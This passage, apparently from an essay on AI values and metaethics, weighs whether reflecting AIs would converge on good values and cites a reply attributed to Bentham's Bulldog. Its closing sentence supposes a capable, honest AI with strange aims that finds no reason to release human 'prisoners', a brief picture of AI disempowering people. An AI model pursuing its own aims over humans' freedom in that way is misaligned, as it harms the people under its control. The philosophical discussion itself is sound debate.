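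If there are no moral facts, setting up the parliament requires someone to decide what counts as ideal reflection and which compromises are reasonable. Moorhouse and MacAskill's arguments suggest that different choices would lead to different results. The AIs' starting values would then matter a great deal, even though the point of having them reflect was to avoid relying on anyone's starting values.

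Bentham's Bulldog can answer that human values will drift too, that humans may also lock in bad ones, and that the AIs only have to do better than humans would. This is a fair answer, and it could justify giving a considerate AI more influence than a careless government. But the AI might do better simply because its developers had made it considerate. An AI with the moss-cataloguer's aims could be honest about its motives, brilliant at philosophy, open to argument and excellent at running a company, and still find no argument that gave it a reason to let the prisoners out.
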